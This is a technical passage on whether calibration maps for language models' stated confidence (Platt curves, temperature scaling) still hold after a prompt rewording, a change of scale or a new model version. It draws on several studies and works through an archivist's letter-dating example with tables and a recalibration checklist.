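Another one-parameter option is to keep the slope of the letters' Platt curve and refit only the intercept b, so that the mean corrected probability on the graded photographs equals the model's accuracy on them. This is the right correction when only the overall accuracy has changed, and it resembles the offsets that Murphy fitted for each source of forecasting questions. With 16 photographs, b has a standard error of about 0.5, so a corrected 57% could easily be anywhere from 45% to 69%. With 100 photographs, the range narrows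 to about 52% to 62%.

The archivist should draw the photographs at random from the 5,000 and grade them before looking at the old curve's predictions. If the 100 graded photographs include a fair number of wrong dates, they are also enough to fit a new slope. The old curve from the letters is then useful mainly as a comparison. If the new curve doesn't have a clearly lower Brier score than the old one on photographs left out of the fit, the archivist can fit one curve to the combined grades from the letters and photographs.

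## Reusing a map after the prompt or the model version changes

Even when the letters stay the same, the archivist may rewrite the prompt to get shorter replies, or the supplier may retire the model and offer a newer one. The stored curve still turns a stated 90% into 57%, but that 57% describes only the original model answering the original prompt.

### A reworded prompt

Shen reran three of the eleven small models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt. Accuracy changed by at most four points and the median stated confidence was still between 90% and 95%, so the overconfidence didn't come from one particular wording. Maps fitted to the new replies brought the ECE down to 0.09 or less, but this doesn't show that the old maps would still have worked.

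The ranking of answers by confidence may have changed too. The three models had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.52 and 0.63 with the original prompt, and between 0.54 and 0.58 with the new one. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B, the only model with a certified threshold on TruthfulQA, fell from 0.63 by about 0.05 or more. With 617 test questions, chance could explain much of that drop, but anyone relying on the threshold would have to check it again.

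Afrin and Shihab also fitted a new map for each prompt. They tried two paraphrases of their prompt and a version that changed the order of the texts. A temperature fitted on 16 graded answers lowered the mean Brier score by 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the version.

Xia and colleagues measured how much a model's stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt. They asked eleven models, with 7 to 123 billion parameters, for short factual answers and then, in a second turn, for a confidence in each answer. They reworded either the request for the answer or the request for the confidence. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the stated confidences across the wordings that gave the same answer.

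| What changed | Wordings | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The request for the answer | 10 | 1.4 points |
| The request for the confidence | 7 | 8.7 points |

The seven confidence requests included three scales, the words "probability", "confidence" and "certainty", and two lists of phrases such as "Highly Likely". The resulting scores correlated more strongly when only the scale or the key word changed than when the model had to pick a phrase. Larger models were more consistent, and those with 32 billion parameters or fewer struggled most, especially when the phrases were lettered options. Part of the spread may come from a mistake in the "certainty" prompt, which as printed asks for a number between 0 and 10 although its label gives the scale as 0 to 1.

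A spread of 8.7 points matters a lot near the top of the scale, where the archive's curve is steep. A new prompt wording that moves the model's usual stated confidence from 90% to 95% would raise the corrected probability from 57% to 67%, even if its answers stayed the same.

The small figure for the answer request also needs care because it leaves out every wording that changed the answer, which happened for 14% of wordings on the easiest set of questions and 36% on the hardest. An average also hides occasional large drops in stated confidence. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer under ten wordings of a request to identify the element with the symbol Ti, but it stated 100% confidence five times and 0% the other five. The archive's curve would convert those to 83% and 3%.

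Asking a model to state its confidence can change its answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 40 problems from a 2023 mathematics competition, ten times each. It was right 86% of the time when it only had to answer and 74% when it also had to state its confidence. Over five sets of mathematics problems, the difference was smaller, 64% against 60%.

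### Steady percentages with an unsteady order

A model that always states 95% is perfectly steady under rewording, so a small spread doesn't show that the percentages keep their order. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested the order directly on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three ways:

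- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

They compared the results by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Before the experiment, they set 0.60 as the minimum for agreement. The correlation was 0.13 between number and label, −0.07 between number and choice, and 0.25 between label and choice.

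The stated confidences had little order to preserve, because 87% of them were 90 or higher. They also conflicted with the models' choices about whether to answer. A model that is right with probability p scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. But the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

These are small models, and the three formats differ more than most rewordings do. Still, someone who replaces a number with a list of phrases will probably need a new map. Averages over many answers are steadier across prompts. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks the phrases that three reasoning models used when proposing an answer by average stated confidence. The ranking was nearly the same under three confidence prompts, with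 a mean rank correlation of at least 0.93. This is only weak evidence about whether two individual answers keep their order.

### From 0–100 to 0–10

If a new prompt changes the confidence scale, dividing by 10 or 100 puts every reply back between 0 and 1, but the old map also needs the accuracy at each confidence level to stay the same. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini had a Brier score of 0.36 and an ECE of 0.41 on a set of factual questions, whether the scale ran from 0 to 100 or from 0% to 100%. Other formats, including 0 to 20, gave similar results. These scores are averages over all the answers, so they don't show whether the accuracy at each level stayed the same.

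A coarser scale changes that accuracy by merging levels. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 on 42% of the questions, and a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 has no 95. The archive's model has the same problem with the 40 letters it rated 95%, of which 28 are right. Suppose it gives half of them a 9 and half a 10, with 14 right in each half.

| Reply on the 0–10 scale | Letters | Correct | Observed accuracy | Old curve |
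|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80 | 50 | 63% | 57% |
| 10 | 50 | 38 | 76% | 83% |

With a threshold of 80%, the archivist would accept the answers for all 50 letters at the top level, and 24% of them would be wrong, although the answers are the same as before. Moving to a finer scale can cause the opposite problem, because the model may start using levels that were not in the calibration set.

A new wording can also make a model leave out the number more often. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave no number in 21% of its replies to Afrin and Shihab's first prompt, and in 59% of its replies to one paraphrase. With that paraphrase, coverage could not exceed 41%, whatever the map. The share of replies with a readable percentage is the easiest thing to check after a change of prompt, since it needs no grading.

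### One map for several models

Shen's ablation is evidence that different models need different corrections, so a change of version may matter. Using one temperature per task did hardly better than using one for everything, while using one for each combination of model and task did much better. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison shows only that knowing the model helps when the task is already known. Shen did not test one temperature per model shared across tasks.

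The fitted temperatures differ widely between models on the same questions. On ARC, Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction, but the best temperature for Gemma3-4B was 3.24, which turns a stated 90% into 66%. On TruthfulQA, the best temperature for Gemma3-4B was 57.8, which turns 90% into 51%, while the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B turns it into 56%.

Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family can be just as disruptive. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 75% of the ARC questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 88%, while both typically stated high percentages. A Platt curve fitted on the smaller model would give the larger one a mean confidence of roughly 75%, about 13 points too low. The larger model's uncorrected ECE was only 0.043, so applying the smaller model's curve would make its calibration worse than leaving its percentages uncorrected.

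### From one release to the next

Published calibration errors differ a great deal between releases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a correct map for the first models tested would output less than 10% on average. The leading entries of late 2026 answer at least 32% of the questions correctly, so the same map would be at least 20 points too low for them on average, unless they stated much higher percentages than the earlier models did. In ConfidenceBench, some models are underconfident and others overconfident, so a new release may need a correction in the opposite direction.

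There seems to be no published test that fits a map to one release's stated percentages and applies it to the next. The closest evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who followed Qwen3-8B through extra training on mathematics problems. The training rewarded correct answers, and in a second experiment the reward also depended on how accurate the stated confidence was. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions.

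| Reward | Stage | Questions | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Before training | Mathematics | 47% | 98% |
| Correct answers | After 120 steps | Mathematics | 60% | 97% |
| Correct answers | Before training | Factual | 31% | 93% |
| Correct answers | After 120 steps | Factual | 31% | 91% |
| Answers and confidence | After 40 steps | Mathematics | 54% | 86% |
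| Answers and confidence | After 80 steps | Mathematics | 56% | 60% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model better at mathematics but barely changed its stated confidence. A map fitted before training would give an average of about 47% on the mathematics problems, roughly 13 points below the new accuracy. It would probably still be better than the uncorrected percentages, which had an ECE of 0.34 after training. On factual questions, neither the accuracy nor the percentages changed much, so the old map might well still have worked. Checking an old map on one task therefore doesn't show whether it works for the new version on another.

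The confidence reward had the opposite effect. Between steps 40 and 80, accuracy rose by 2 points and mean stated confidence fell by 26. At step 80, the percentages were nearly right without recalibration, with an ECE of 0.10, and a map fitted at step 40 would have lowered them again.

Such training may also change how well the percentages rank the answers, but the evidence conflicts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, three such methods cut the ECE from about 25% to between 8% and 14%, but AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. In Ni and colleagues' mathematics tests, AUROC was 0.86 after training with the confidence reward and 0.72 after training without it. A release with a lower calibration error may therefore need less correction but sort the archivist's letters less well.

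Ni and colleagues trained a small network on Qwen3-8B's replies from one training stage to predict from the model's internal values whether an answer was right, then applied the network at another stage. Its ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12 and its AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89. But this network uses thousands of internal values instead of one stated percentage, and two stages of one training run are probably more alike than two commercial releases.

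A change in how long the model reasons calls for the same caution as a new release. GPT-4 stated 100% on every grade-school mathematics problem once it reasoned before answering, so a map fitted on its earlier, more varied percentages would have been useless. There is little direct evidence on the effort settings of current models. Xia and colleagues found a higher ECE for reasoning models than for ordinary ones on all four of their question sets (0.46 against 0.35 on trivia, for example), but their reasoning models were among the smaller ones in the study, so size may explain the difference.

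### A map that is one version behind

Suppose the supplier replaces the archivist's model, and the new version is right 90% of the time when it states 90%. The old curve still changes 90% to 57%. The expected Brier score is then (0.57 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.20, compared with 0.09 if the 90% is left uncorrected. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracies.

| New version's accuracy at a stated 90% | Old curve (57%) | No map (90%) | Refitted map |
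|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 57% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Using the old curve is better than using no map as long as the new accuracy is below 73.5%, the midpoint between 57% and 90%. For an archivist who has to use a new version before grading anything, the old curve is therefore the better guess if that version is probably still very overconfident.

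The direction of the change matters more for decisions than for the Brier score. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.20, the old map sends all the letters stated at 90% to a person at a cost of 0.20 each, when accepting them would cost 0.10. In the reverse case, the old version was well calibrated and the new one is right only 57% of the time at a stated 90%. The old map leaves the 90% unchanged, so the archivist accepts the letters at an average cost of 0.43 each, when reviewing them would cost 0.20. The Brier score rises by 0.11 in both cases, but the extra cost per letter is 0.10 in the first and 0.23 in the second.

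### Keeping a map up to date

A map is usable only with a description of the setup that produced it. Afrin and Shihab reran their open models with an unchanged prompt and got exactly the same scores, so scores can stay the same when the setup does. However, they had not recorded the exact revisions of the first eight models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 they had only a dated identifier. The example record below, which uses invented names, describes the setup behind the archive's curve.

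```json
{
  "model": "supplier-model-2026-10-01",
  "reasoning_effort": "low",
  "sampling_temperature": 0,
  "prompt_file": "letter-year-v3.txt",
  "scale": "0-100",
  "map": {"type": "platt_logit", "a": 0.54, "b": -0.89, "clip": 0.99},
  "calibration_letters": 200,
  "accuracy": 0.58,
  "share_with_percentage": 0.98
}
```

The program that applies the map should compare the first five fields with the current request and stop if any differ. The archivist can then handle each change the same way.

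1. Request a dated version of the model, and keep it until the supplier withdraws it.
2. Before switching, run the new prompt or version on the 200 calibration letters. Their true years are already known, so the only cost is the extra requests.
3. Compare the share of replies with a readable percentage, and how often each percentage occurs, with the old results.
4. Grade the new answers, apply the old map to the new percentages, and compare the mean corrected probability with the new accuracy.
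5. Refit the map if the difference exceeds a limit set in advance, and choose the threshold again.

The third step takes no extra work, but it can't replace the fourth. It would have detected the change in the model trained with a confidence reward, whose stated percentages fell by 26 points. But it would have missed the change in the model trained only for correct answers, whose percentages hardly moved while its accuracy rose by 13 points.

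Running both versions on the same letters also reduces the noise. Suppose the new version corrects 30 of the old mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Accuracy rises by 20 letters in 200, or 10 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, compared with nearly 5 if each version ran on a different sample of 200. But if the archive has published the old letters' dates, a newer model may have seen them in training, and it would then look better on those letters than on the rest of the collection. Including some freshly graded letters guards against that.

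For fresh letters, a reasonable limit on the difference in step 4 is two standard errors. Calculated from the archive's corrected probabilities, the standard error is about √(0.22/n) for n letters. The last column of the table gives the approximate chance of noticing a real change of 13 points, the size that Ni and colleagues' results imply for mathematics.

| Letters graded | Refit if the difference exceeds | Chance of noticing a 13-point change |
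|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points | 48% |
| 100 | 9 points | 77% |
| 200 | 7 points | 97% |

A check on 50 letters will catch a very large change but miss a 13-point change about half the time. When nothing has changed, the rule raises an alarm in about one in 20 checks, so the archivist should grade more letters before refitting the map. The difference in step 4 can be near zero even when the map is too high at some confidence levels and too low at others, so the archivist should also look at the new reliability diagram.

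If the sample is small and the difference is large, changing only the intercept b is safer than also fitting a new slope. When all 200 calibration letters are graded automatically, refitting both parameters takes almost no work, and the limit mainly stops the threshold from moving with every chance fluctuation. A certified threshold's guarantee covers only the setup that produced the graded answers, so the archivist has to recalculate the bound after every change, even when the old map passes the check.
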